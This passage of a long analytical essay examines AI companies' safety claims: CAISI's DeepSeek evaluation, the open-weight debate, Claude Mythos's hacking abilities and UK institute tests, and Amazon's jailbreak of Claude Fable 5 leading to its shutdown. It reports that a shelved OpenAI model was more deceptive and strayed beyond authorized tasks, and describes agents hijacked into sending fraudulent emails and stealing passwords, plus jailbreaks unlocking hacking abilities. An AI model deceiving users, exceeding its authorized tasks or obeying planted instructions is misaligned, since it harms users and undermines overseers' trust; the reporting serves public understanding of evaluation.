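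The two companies cooperated despite a dispute. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools that same month, alleging that OpenAI's programmers had broken its terms of service while building new models.

### No second exchange

The two companies do not appear to have published another round of tests. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that they had come close to an agreement. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote that the deal got as far as contracts before it collapsed, which he took as a sign of a weakness in all voluntary safety agreements. Earlier that month, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that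 OpenAI was working on safety issues with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. That may lead to something wider, but companies can work together on safety without publishing tests of one another's products.

When a deal between two companies to test each other's models falls through, the public learns very little, because outsiders usually can't tell which company backed out or whether the reason was safety, trade secrets or legal terms.

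### The US government tests DeepSeek

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the US Department of Commerce. On September 30, 2025, it published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 sets of test questions and tasks. The table gives figures from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, with a question about each.

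| Subject | CAISI's finding | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacking | Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions | What were the two rates? A ratio of 12 could mean 12% and 1%, or 60% and 5% |
| Jailbreaks | The same model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for US models | Did the US models have extra filters? |
| Chinese government narratives | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading ones | Who decided what was misleading? |
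| Cost | One US model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance | What about the other US models? |

Hijacking and jailbreaking endanger different people. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks such as handling email, and an attacker hijacks it by planting instructions in the material it reads. The victim is usually the person or company using the agent. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails and stole passwords. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and strangers are at risk. The hijacking result therefore matters most to a business choosing a model.

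The jailbreak figures point in the same direction as Amodei's claim but do not confirm it. CAISI got its 94% with a common jailbreak technique, which would have been unnecessary if the model had no safeguards. It also tested an updated version of R1 that came out after Amodei's interview, and it asked about many kinds of crime. It tested only two other companies' products, so it did not show that DeepSeek was the worst of all models.

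The comparison may not have been quite even. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reported that CAISI ran the models from their weights and not through the companies' own services. CAISI could do that with the open-weight models DeepSeek and gpt-oss, but OpenAI and Anthropic have not released the weights of GPT-5 or Opus 4. CAISI presumably reached those through an online service, where filters might have blocked some requests. But filters would have to account for a very large share of the gap between 94% and 8% to change the conclusion. Comparing DeepSeek only with gpt-oss would avoid this problem.

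MeriTalk wrongly reported that DeepSeek's models cost 35% more than a comparable US model. If the US model costs 35% less, DeepSeek's models cost about 54% more.

### Was CAISI promoting American products?

CAISI neither makes nor sells AI models, so its evaluation was independent in the usual sense. But the department that oversees it wants American companies to win. In the announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted." In his AI Action Plan, President Trump had told CAISI to study Chinese models and publish the results. Critics could understandably read the evaluation as government advertising.

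Lutnick's conclusion went beyond CAISI's tests, which compared DeepSeek with models from two American companies. MeriTalk noted that xAI's Grok was not among them. Including Grok 4, which xAI had released that July without a safety report, might have made the American record look less uniform. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) later gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, and described inadequate safety as a global problem.

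The political-narratives test is the easiest to dispute, because a government judged which statements about a rival government were misleading. Winsome Marketing, a marketing agency, complained on its blog that the report did not specify the narratives or explain how CAISI had judged accuracy. iHLS reported that CAISI asked 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, in English and Chinese. The security tests depend less on opinion, since almost anyone would agree that an agent should not send its user's password to a stranger.

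CAISI's motive is a reason to check its figures, which other laboratories can do for DeepSeek because the weights are public. It is a better reason to worry about which models get reported on. If a government publishes prominent reports on foreign models and says less about domestic ones, the public can get a lopsided picture even when every figure is right. CAISI's evaluation of another Chinese model that November was not wholly negative, however. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* called that model the most capable yet from a Chinese developer, though still behind the leading American ones.

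CAISI's later evaluation of DeepSeek V4 shows how much results depend on who picks the tests. V4 looked roughly equal to the best US models on the tests that DeepSeek had chosen for its own report, but it fell behind on others from CAISI's collection. NIST says that CAISI had committed to its overall set of tests in advance. Doing so prevents a tester from dropping results it dislikes, but CAISI could still have chosen tests on which it expected American models to do well. These tests measured ability, not safety, but a company or government can select safety tests in the same way.

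### The argument over open-weight models

By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. Like fear advertising, the warning covered a whole type of product, and both companies mainly sell closed models instead.

The safety argument is that a company can do less about a problem it discovers after releasing a model's weights. When people use a model through its maker's servers, the company can close a dangerous user's account, add a filter or replace the model for everyone overnight. Once it has released the weights, it can do none of this, as Amodei pointed out. It can publish a safer version, but people who want the old one can keep it. They can also retrain their copy so that it stops refusing, and no one will see what they ask it. If a company finds out a month after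 release that its model gives real help to someone building a weapon, it can't undo the release. On this view, regulators should therefore examine such a model more closely before its release.

Defenders of open models answer that the same lack of control protects the public from the companies, because no single firm can cut off a user, raise the price for everyone or decide which research to allow. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research," because researchers can modify and study open models more freely. Clem Delangue runs Hugging Face, which hosts open models and so has a stake in the question. He argued in a July 2026 statement, quoted by Common Dreams, that solving AI safety required "broad access to AI for every defender." If only a few companies can release powerful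 models, their mistakes affect everybody, and outsiders have fewer ways to find them.

The critics also suspect the companies' motives. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned of regulatory capture, in which established companies obtain rules that keep competitors out. If a law required $4 million of safety testing a year, a company with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.04% of it on testing, while one with $20 million would spend 20%. A rule requiring developers to be able to withdraw their models would amount to a ban on open-weight models, because their developers could not comply however much they spent.

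A warning about open-weight models costs OpenAI and Anthropic much less than Lorillard's fear advertising cost Lorillard, because most of the lost business would be other companies'. The warning alone is therefore weak evidence of danger. But the argument about recall holds no matter who makes it, because nobody can take back a file that thousands of people have copied.

The two companies' positions also differed more than the headline suggested. OpenAI has released open-weight models of its own, and its spokesperson told Axios that Chinese advances were "not an argument against openness." The company wanted a national system for evaluating new models. It also objected to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a competitor's model, but that objection is more about copying than safety.

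Amodei's emphasis seems to have shifted. In the 2025 interview he said that whether a company released its weights was "mostly" a red herring and that the model's power was what mattered. But he also said he would not want a very powerful model released. His later warning is consistent with these statements if open models had become powerful enough by then, which tests could establish.

Anthropic had also supported a Massachusetts bill that would require independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports and penalties. OpenAI endorsed a version without those requirements. Anthropic's support for rules that would bind its own models is some evidence that its concern is sincere, although a large company can bear the expense of complying more easily than a small one.

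Much of the disagreement is about how much an open-weight model increases the harm an attacker can do. Researchers could measure this by giving volunteers a harmless task that needs the same skills as a dangerous one. They would randomly assign each volunteer to use web search alone, a hosted model with its normal safeguards, or an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. If the open-weight group did far better than the other two groups, the case for scrutiny before release would be strong. The power to recall a model would matter less than Amodei suggests if people with the hosted model got around its safeguards and did nearly as well as the open-weight group.

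Investigators could also record which models criminals use, adjusting for how many people use each one, and count the security flaws that defenders repaired with open models when they could not have used a closed one. The danger of concentration is harder to test in advance, but after a rule took effect, economists could check whether small developers stopped releasing models and whether prices rose. Lawmakers could get some evidence of each side's motives sooner by proposing the same limit on dangerous capabilities for open and closed models, with public money to pay for small developers' tests. Opposition from OpenAI and Anthropic would make Sacks's explanation more plausible, and opposition from developers of open models would be harder to attribute to the cost of testing.

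## Claude Mythos and the charge of marketing by fear

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not put it on general sale, largely because the model was so good at breaking into computer systems. Unlike the warnings about open-weight models, which were mostly about other companies' products, this warning was about Anthropic's own.

### What Anthropic announced

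A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working attack that uses it. Anthropic said in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that Mythos had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic claimed that AI models could now beat all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

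*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos did so 181 times. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos gives two reasons for caution about that number. The test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that keeps a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer, and nearly every success relied on the same two flaws, which Firefox's developers had already fixed.

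Eleven other organizations joined Anthropic as launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 others that maintain important software also got access. They could use Mythos only for cybersecurity. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free usage, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups and promised to publicly report what it had learned within 90 days.

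Outsiders could not check most of this at the time. More than 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched, so describing them would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that some of their claims were "difficult to verify," and they published cryptographic hashes of some findings instead of describing them. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and anyone who later sees the document can check that it matches. This stops a company from inventing a discovery afterward, but readers can't judge how serious the discovery is until the company releases the document.

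The figure of "thousands" was partly an estimate. Security contractors hired by Anthropic had checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. Anthropic assumed that the results for the rest would be similar.

A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also saying that the product is powerful. In its announcement, Anthropic also warned that such abilities could soon spread "beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely." This implied that Anthropic was one of the careful companies and that some competitors might not be, though it named none.

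### Altman's charge

On April 21, Sam Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing." He was speaking with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, on *The Great Reset at OpenAI*, an episode of the podcast Core Memory. He conceded that some of the concern about models like Claude Mythos was real.

The charge resembles the one against Lorillard, which frightened smokers and then sold them Kent cigarettes. Anthropic had described an alarming threat and, on the same page, offered selected organizations early access to a defense against it. But Altman's concession that the danger is partly real makes his accusation hard to test. Evidence of danger doesn't refute him, because a true warning can still be good advertising. Outsiders can partly check whether Anthropic exaggerated, but they mostly can't check its motives.

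Altman had a motive as well. OpenAI competes with Anthropic for the same customers, and it released its own new model, GPT-5.5, later that week.

OpenAI also gave its investors a different explanation, according to Adepu in *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns*. It told them that Anthropic was holding Mythos back because the company lacked the computing power to offer it widely. Both this explanation and Anthropic's could be true. A company short of chips loses less by withholding a dangerous model, so it may find caution easier.

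### Could smaller models do the same?

The sceptics' most cited evidence came from AISLE, a company that sells its own AI system for finding vulnerabilities. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes giving small, cheap models the pieces of code in which Mythos had made its best-known discoveries. All eight models found the flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, and the smallest cost 11 cents per million tokens. On the subtler OpenBSD flaw, one of the eight worked out the whole problem and another came close.

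Fort's team made the task easier for the small models, though, by giving them the relevant function and some background about it. Mythos had to find the flaw in a large program. Fort acknowledged that his experiments did not show that small models could find and exploit the flaw from start to finish.

After Fort published, a reader tried one of the small models on the repaired FreeBSD code, and it still reported a flaw. Fort then ran six models three times each on the repaired version. They raised a false alarm in 12 of the 18 runs, and only one model was right every time. Suppose a program has 1,000 functions, one of them flawed. A model that always spots the flaw but also flags two thirds of the sound functions would produce 667 warnings, 666 of them false. Repaired code probably looks more suspicious than ordinary code, so the real rate would be lower, but somebody would still have to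 sort through the warnings.

*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* criticized the hints AISLE had given the models. In the discussion under the essay, Fort called the small-model tests "toy experiments." He said that AISLE's full system had found new flaws in heavily tested software and sometimes did better than Mythos. His claim is about a well-designed system, so it doesn't show that an amateur with a cheap model could do the same.

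Much of this dispute was about finding flaws, but Anthropic's main worry was the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks, as Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*. Fort himself thought Mythos might have a real advantage in developing such attacks.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped* (2026) draws the same distinction. Epoch, a research group, combined about 15 tests, mostly of exploit writing, and put Mythos roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. It was less sure how much Mythos had improved at finding flaws. In May, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded for 21 notable organizations was 262% above its 2025 level, but Anthropic had just given its partners a lot of free usage, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos found one minor vulnerability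 in curl, a program that other AI tools had already searched.

So the sceptics were right that Anthropic had presented two abilities as one, and that it had shown a much smaller advance in the first. Epoch still concluded that the model's abilities were not just hype.

### What the British tests found

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos and published its results in mid-April, about a week before Altman spoke. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. In the first, a model must break into a small, self-contained system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of them before April 2025.

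The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from looking around the network to taking it over completely. The institute estimated that a human would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed another simulation, "Cooling Tower," which involved industrial equipment.

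The simulated network had no defenders, and Mythos was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute wrote that it "cannot say for sure" whether Mythos could attack a well-defended system. But the institute also capped how much text Mythos could process, and Mythos was still improving when it reached the cap. The tests could therefore have made Mythos look either more or less dangerous than it was.

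| Anthropic's claim in April | What the institute's tests add |
|---|---|
| Mythos is a leap beyond earlier models | Support it, especially for long attacks |
| Mythos can attack without human help | Support it for small, weakly defended networks that the attacker has already entered |
| Mythos has found thousands of serious flaws in real software | Do not address it |
| AI can beat all but the most skilled humans | Do not settle it, since no humans competed in the simulated attack |
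| General release would be too risky | Leave it open, because the tests had no defenders and did not measure how well safeguards would work |

Anthropic had disclosed similar limits itself. Its system card reported that outside testers found Mythos capable of attacking "small-scale enterprise networks with weak security posture," and that the model did not find a new way to escape a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. Anthropic left these limits out of the main announcement, which far more people read.

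The AI Security Institute later tested the newer version that Anthropic's partners were using. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing* reports that this version finished the network attack in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The first results had therefore understated what the partners' version could do. Ten attempts is a small sample, however. If both versions had a 45% chance of finishing the network attack on each attempt, their scores would still differ by three or more in about a quarter of such comparisons. No model had finished Cooling Tower before, which is a further reason to think that the improvement was real.

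Hardly anyone else could have done this work. When a company withholds a product, outsiders lack the means to check its claims about it. *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos*, by the AI critic Marcus, reports this as one of the complaints. The institute's access also depended on Anthropic's consent. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says that Anthropic launched a later version in September without letting the institute test it first, and did not explain why.

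### OpenAI restricts a model of its own

On April 30, nine days after accusing Anthropic, Altman announced that OpenAI would offer GPT-5.5-Cyber to "critical cyber defenders." Neowin's *OpenAI doubles down on cyber defense* quotes his post, in which he said OpenAI would work with the government on "trusted access." The same day, the AI Security Institute published its results for GPT-5.5, the model GPT-5.5-Cyber was based on.

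| Test | Mythos, first version | Mythos, newer version | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert tasks | 68.6% | Not reported | 71.4% |
| Network attack | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10, and 3 of 10 in the later report |
| Cooling Tower | None | 3 of 10 | None |

The scores on expert tasks come from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, which gives a lower figure for Mythos than the 73% the institute first published. The gap between the two companies' models was within the margin of error. The first network results do not show which model is better either, because two models that each succeed a quarter of the time would differ by at least one success about four times out of five if each made ten attempts.

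Anthropic had predicted that another company would take 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). By these first results, OpenAI took less than three weeks. But those results compared OpenAI's model with the weaker version of Mythos. Epoch estimated that GPT-5.5 was only two or three months ahead of the trend, while the version of Mythos that Anthropic's partners had was seven months ahead, though the margins of error overlapped.

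OpenAI also restricted a model, but its restriction differed from the one Altman had criticized. OpenAI explained in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber* (2026) that GPT-5.5-Cyber was not meant to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. It was mainly more willing to help with security work such as testing an exploit. Anyone could already use GPT-5.5, with safeguards that blocked such requests. OpenAI therefore restricted only the version with fewer safeguards, whereas Anthropic kept Claude Mythos off the market entirely.

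Anthropic then moved toward OpenAI's approach. On June 9, nine weeks after the announcement, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 were the same underlying model, and that Fable 5 passed risky requests to a weaker model. In Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), an Anthropic manager said the company now had more confidence in its safeguards. This was consistent with Anthropic's statement in April that it eventually wanted to release such models once it had better safeguards. Within days of the release, a government order led Anthropic to shut off both models.

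OpenAI's restriction weakens one version of Altman's charge, that limiting access was merely a stunt. OpenAI had no wish to flatter Anthropic, yet it also limited its hacking tool with the fewest safeguards to vetted customers. This is little evidence of whether Anthropic exaggerated the danger, and Altman had never denied that some danger existed.

Shared incentives could also explain why both companies restricted access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described selective access as "the best of both worlds" because it let the companies keep dangerous abilities from criminals and still find a way to charge for them. Security firms that could not get the best models risked falling behind those that could. An AI company would want that power over its customers whether or not its model was dangerous, so we can't infer much about either company's motives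 from its decision to restrict access.

### What withholding Mythos cost

Keeping a finished product off the market is a costly signal only if the company loses more in sales than it gains in other ways, and Anthropic gained a lot.

Anthropic got publicity that few companies could buy. RTÉ reported that in the week of the announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to an urgent meeting about the threat. Organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, and by early June it had granted it to more than 200 companies and governments. Anthropic also gained an audience for its policy views. In the announcement, it argued that the United States and its allies had to keep "a decisive lead in AI technology" and offered to help officials assess the risks.

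Anthropic advertised up to $100 million in free usage, valued at the price customers would pay, so the usage probably cost the company less than that. If a dollar's worth of usage costs 40 cents to supply, $100 million of credits costs $40 million. The credits also gave large customers time to build Mythos into their work before they had to pay for it.

Lost sales are harder to judge because they depend on whether OpenAI was right about the shortage of computing power. Suppose a company could earn $500 million in profit by selling a new model for nine weeks, while withholding it would bring publicity and partnerships worth $200 million. If all its computers are already in use serving customers, it must sell less of the old model to sell the new one, so the new model might add only $100 million in profit.

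| | Spare computing power | No spare computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Profit given up | $500 million | $100 million |
| Value of publicity and partnerships | $200 million | $200 million |
| Result of withholding | Loses $300 million | Gains $100 million |

These figures are invented, but they show why the shortage of computing power matters. A company with computing power to spare would lose money by withholding a harmless model and pretending it was dangerous. If computing power were short, the company would profit from the pretense, so the public could learn almost nothing from its decision to withhold the model.

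Anthropic did give something up by keeping Mythos off the market. OpenAI was selling a model that came close to it in security tests, and customers who wanted the strongest model for ordinary programming had a reason to switch. Anthropic wrote in the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out when it will limit a model for safety reasons, had not required the restriction. That makes the decision look more generous, but it also left outsiders with no published threshold to check it against. By the end of April, *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that the White House was also urging Anthropic not to let more organizations use Mythos.

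Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, argues in Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that Anthropic's safety decisions keep turning out to be good for its business and that the company sincerely believes in them anyway. If he is right, Mythos could easily be both a warning and an advertisement. Sincerity would not make the warning accurate, though, and the British tests and Epoch's comparison are much better evidence of its accuracy than anything Anthropic gave up.

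### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI also made a sacrifice when it dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters reported on September 28, 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

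OpenAI's decision to shelve a model is less flattering to the company than the Mythos announcement was to Anthropic. Anthropic held back a model because it was too capable, and customers heard about its abilities as well as the warning. OpenAI held one back because it misbehaved, which gives customers no reason to want it and might make them wonder about OpenAI's other models. A company looking only for publicity would be less likely to choose that story, so the shelving seems the more credible signal, at least on this point.

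The delay may still have cost OpenAI little. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as an unsafe one, so a company with no interest in safety might have delayed it too. OpenAI could keep selling its existing models in the meantime, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. If it lost only about six weeks of extra sales, the cost was real but modest. OpenAI also gained a reputation for caution, which is valuable when governments are considering new rules, though Altman would presumably object to calling that marketing.

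The most useful records of how much each company gave up would be sales forecasts from before the decision, since a company can inflate an estimate of its losses afterward. Records of how busy Anthropic's computers were from April to June would directly test OpenAI's explanation. OpenAI could publish the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, the date it adopted that standard, and the scores of both Astra and the models it did release. If Astra failed a limit that OpenAI had set in advance, and was otherwise ready to sell, OpenAI probably did give up sales. If Astra was also behind schedule or worse than its predecessor at ordinary work, OpenAI may have given a safety reason for a delay that would have happened anyway.

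## Amazon's report on Claude Fable 5 and the shutdown that followed

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after its release, whereas OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra by its own choice. The government acted after Amazon privately told officials that its researchers had bypassed Claude Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon did not publish its findings, so the public learned about them from unnamed sources and from Anthropic, the accused company.

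### From release to recall in three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, along with Mythos 5, the restricted version with fewer safeguards. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, began selling Fable 5 that day. In its announcement, AWS (2026) described the safeguards as strong and "designed to make it safe for broader use."

Amazon's researchers soon found a way around them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed, based partly on two sources familiar with Amazon. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Jassy reportedly added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including other companies'.

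The next day, according to a source at Anthropic, officials called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States. The company had no reliable way to tell which users were American, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone. The government had never before used export controls to halt access to an AI model already on public sale.

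On June 26 Lutnick let approved organizations use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### What Amazon stood to gain or lose

Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. The Next Web's *Amazon's CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic had committed to spending $100 billion on Amazon's cloud. A shutdown would hurt Amazon both as an investor and as a cloud provider. But AWS also offers its own models and other companies', according to AWSInsider's *AWS Adds Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Model to Its AI Portfolio* (2026). Amazon has since added OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Some customers who lost Fable 5 would presumably have bought another model from Amazon.

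Most of Amazon's financial interest therefore lay in Anthropic's success, which makes Amazon's warning more credible than one from a pure competitor. But the warning was a costly signal only if Jassy expected a shutdown, and Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether he did. If he expected a quick repair, telling officials cost Amazon very little. Even a costly warning would show only that Amazon believed its finding was serious.

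Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reported that at least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials that Thursday evening and Friday morning. GeekWire, citing Axios, counts Amazon as one of the five. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened up the model's full hacking abilities. None of these reports names the other companies, some of which may have competed with Anthropic. Six separate discoveries would be much stronger evidence than five companies repeating what Amazon had found.

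It is also unclear whether Amazon volunteered the warning. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. An Amazon spokesperson said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

### Did Anthropic refuse to fix it?

David Sacks, the Trump administration adviser, gave the government's account on X. He wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" had found a jailbreak and that the administration had asked Dario Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, but "Dario refused." According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said that the government had imposed the controls reluctantly and that Anthropic had put keeping its product on sale ahead of safety. He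 thought this was inconsistent with the company's lobbying for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of it would have happened if Anthropic had taken the problem seriously instead of dismissing it as isolated.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic wrote that officials had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak, one that unlocks a few behaviors. It said it had seen a demonstration that found "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities," which other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic argued that no leading company could release anything new if the government recalled every model with such a weakness. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic had never refused to fix a problem.

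Anthropic evidently did not take the models down within 90 minutes. The only evidence on whether it also refused to fix the jailbreak is the two sides' conflicting accounts. Anthropic later spent about two weeks reviewing the report and preparing new safeguards, so demanding a fix that afternoon would in practice have meant demanding that it withdraw the model. But Anthropic's complaint about short notice applies more to the government's alarm than to the jailbreak, which Amazon had already reported to Anthropic.

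The government also had other reasons to act. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models. *The Washington Post* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had also lost trust in Anthropic when it added about 50 organizations to the 111 they had approved to use Mythos. Senator Mark Warner questioned whether hostility toward the company, which was still fighting the Pentagon in court, had played a part. Sacks denied any connection. Because the government had so many possible motives, its order is weak evidence of how serious Amazon's finding was.

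### More dangerous than what?

The central question in the dispute was whether the model, with its safeguards bypassed, was more dangerous than models people could already use. A jailbreak that helps an attacker find a flaw is a much smaller problem if a dozen other products would find the same flaw for anyone who asked.

An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. Anthropic largely agreed about Mythos. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), its account of the affair, it called Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. But the official was judging the model behind Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had also reported, in the system card for the two models, that with those safeguards Fable 5 performed about as well on such tasks as the older Claude Opus 4.8, because the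 safeguards passed risky requests to that model.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. People familiar with Amazon's concerns described the work similarly in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Anthropic then tried other models, and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested on the exploit, at least eight including its own less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

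Anthropic, the accused company, made this comparison itself and badly needed this result. It named the models it compared, which Amodei had not done when he called DeepSeek's model the worst Anthropic had tested. Anyone with Amazon's report could therefore repeat the test, but Anthropic did not publish the report or state how many attempts each model had needed.

Even if the comparison is right, it leaves a gap. Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic showed the report, wrote that the flaws were either publicly known already or planted in the code on purpose. Easy flaws cannot reveal how much of a model's ability a bypass has exposed. Suppose a tester used 20 easy flaws and 20 that only a top expert would find:

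| | Easy flaws found | Hard flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| Older model, no bypass | 20 | 1 |
| Fable 5, if the bypass exposes little | 20 | 1 |
| Fable 5, if the bypass exposes everything | 20 | 12 |

If Amazon tested only flaws like those in the first column, all three rows would look the same. Anthropic's comparison would then show that Amazon had not demonstrated a special danger, but it would not rule one out. Trying the same bypass on hard flaws would come much closer to showing whether the danger existed. Anthropic wrote that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it gave no results from such a test.

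### Who confirmed Anthropic's account

Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, supported Anthropic. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read the report, and that it showed Fable 5 doing ordinary defensive work. Willison (2026) quotes her telling *The Atlantic* that Anthropic was not paying her. She also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, so she had ties to both sides. But Anthropic had chosen her, and she described reading the report but not repeating its tests. Andrew Morris, founder of the security firm GreyNoise, told *The Wall Street Journal* that Amazon's results, which covered at least four programs, were "still a long way from dangerous cybersecurity information."

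More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, they wrote that other models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi, could reproduce the reported results. Moussouris acknowledged that her fellow signers had not read Amazon's report. They were better placed to judge what other models could do than what Amazon had found.

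CAISI, the US government's testing body, could have offered a more independent view. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong." This would be a striking verdict, because CAISI is part of Lutnick's department and he had just treated the safeguards as inadequate. But CAISI does not appear to have published it, and the quote is about the strength of the safeguards, not the baseline. CAISI does publish some work of this kind. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists an assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, that it carried out jointly with CAISI.

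The British institute had itself broken through Fable 5's safeguards. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, recounts that the institute's testers developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks that the model carries out by itself. Anthropic disclosed this in the model card, though it maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behavior. The institute had found a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. If officials objected to any model whose safeguards an expert could bypass, they had as much reason to object to GPT-5.5.

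### Blocking 99% of one technique

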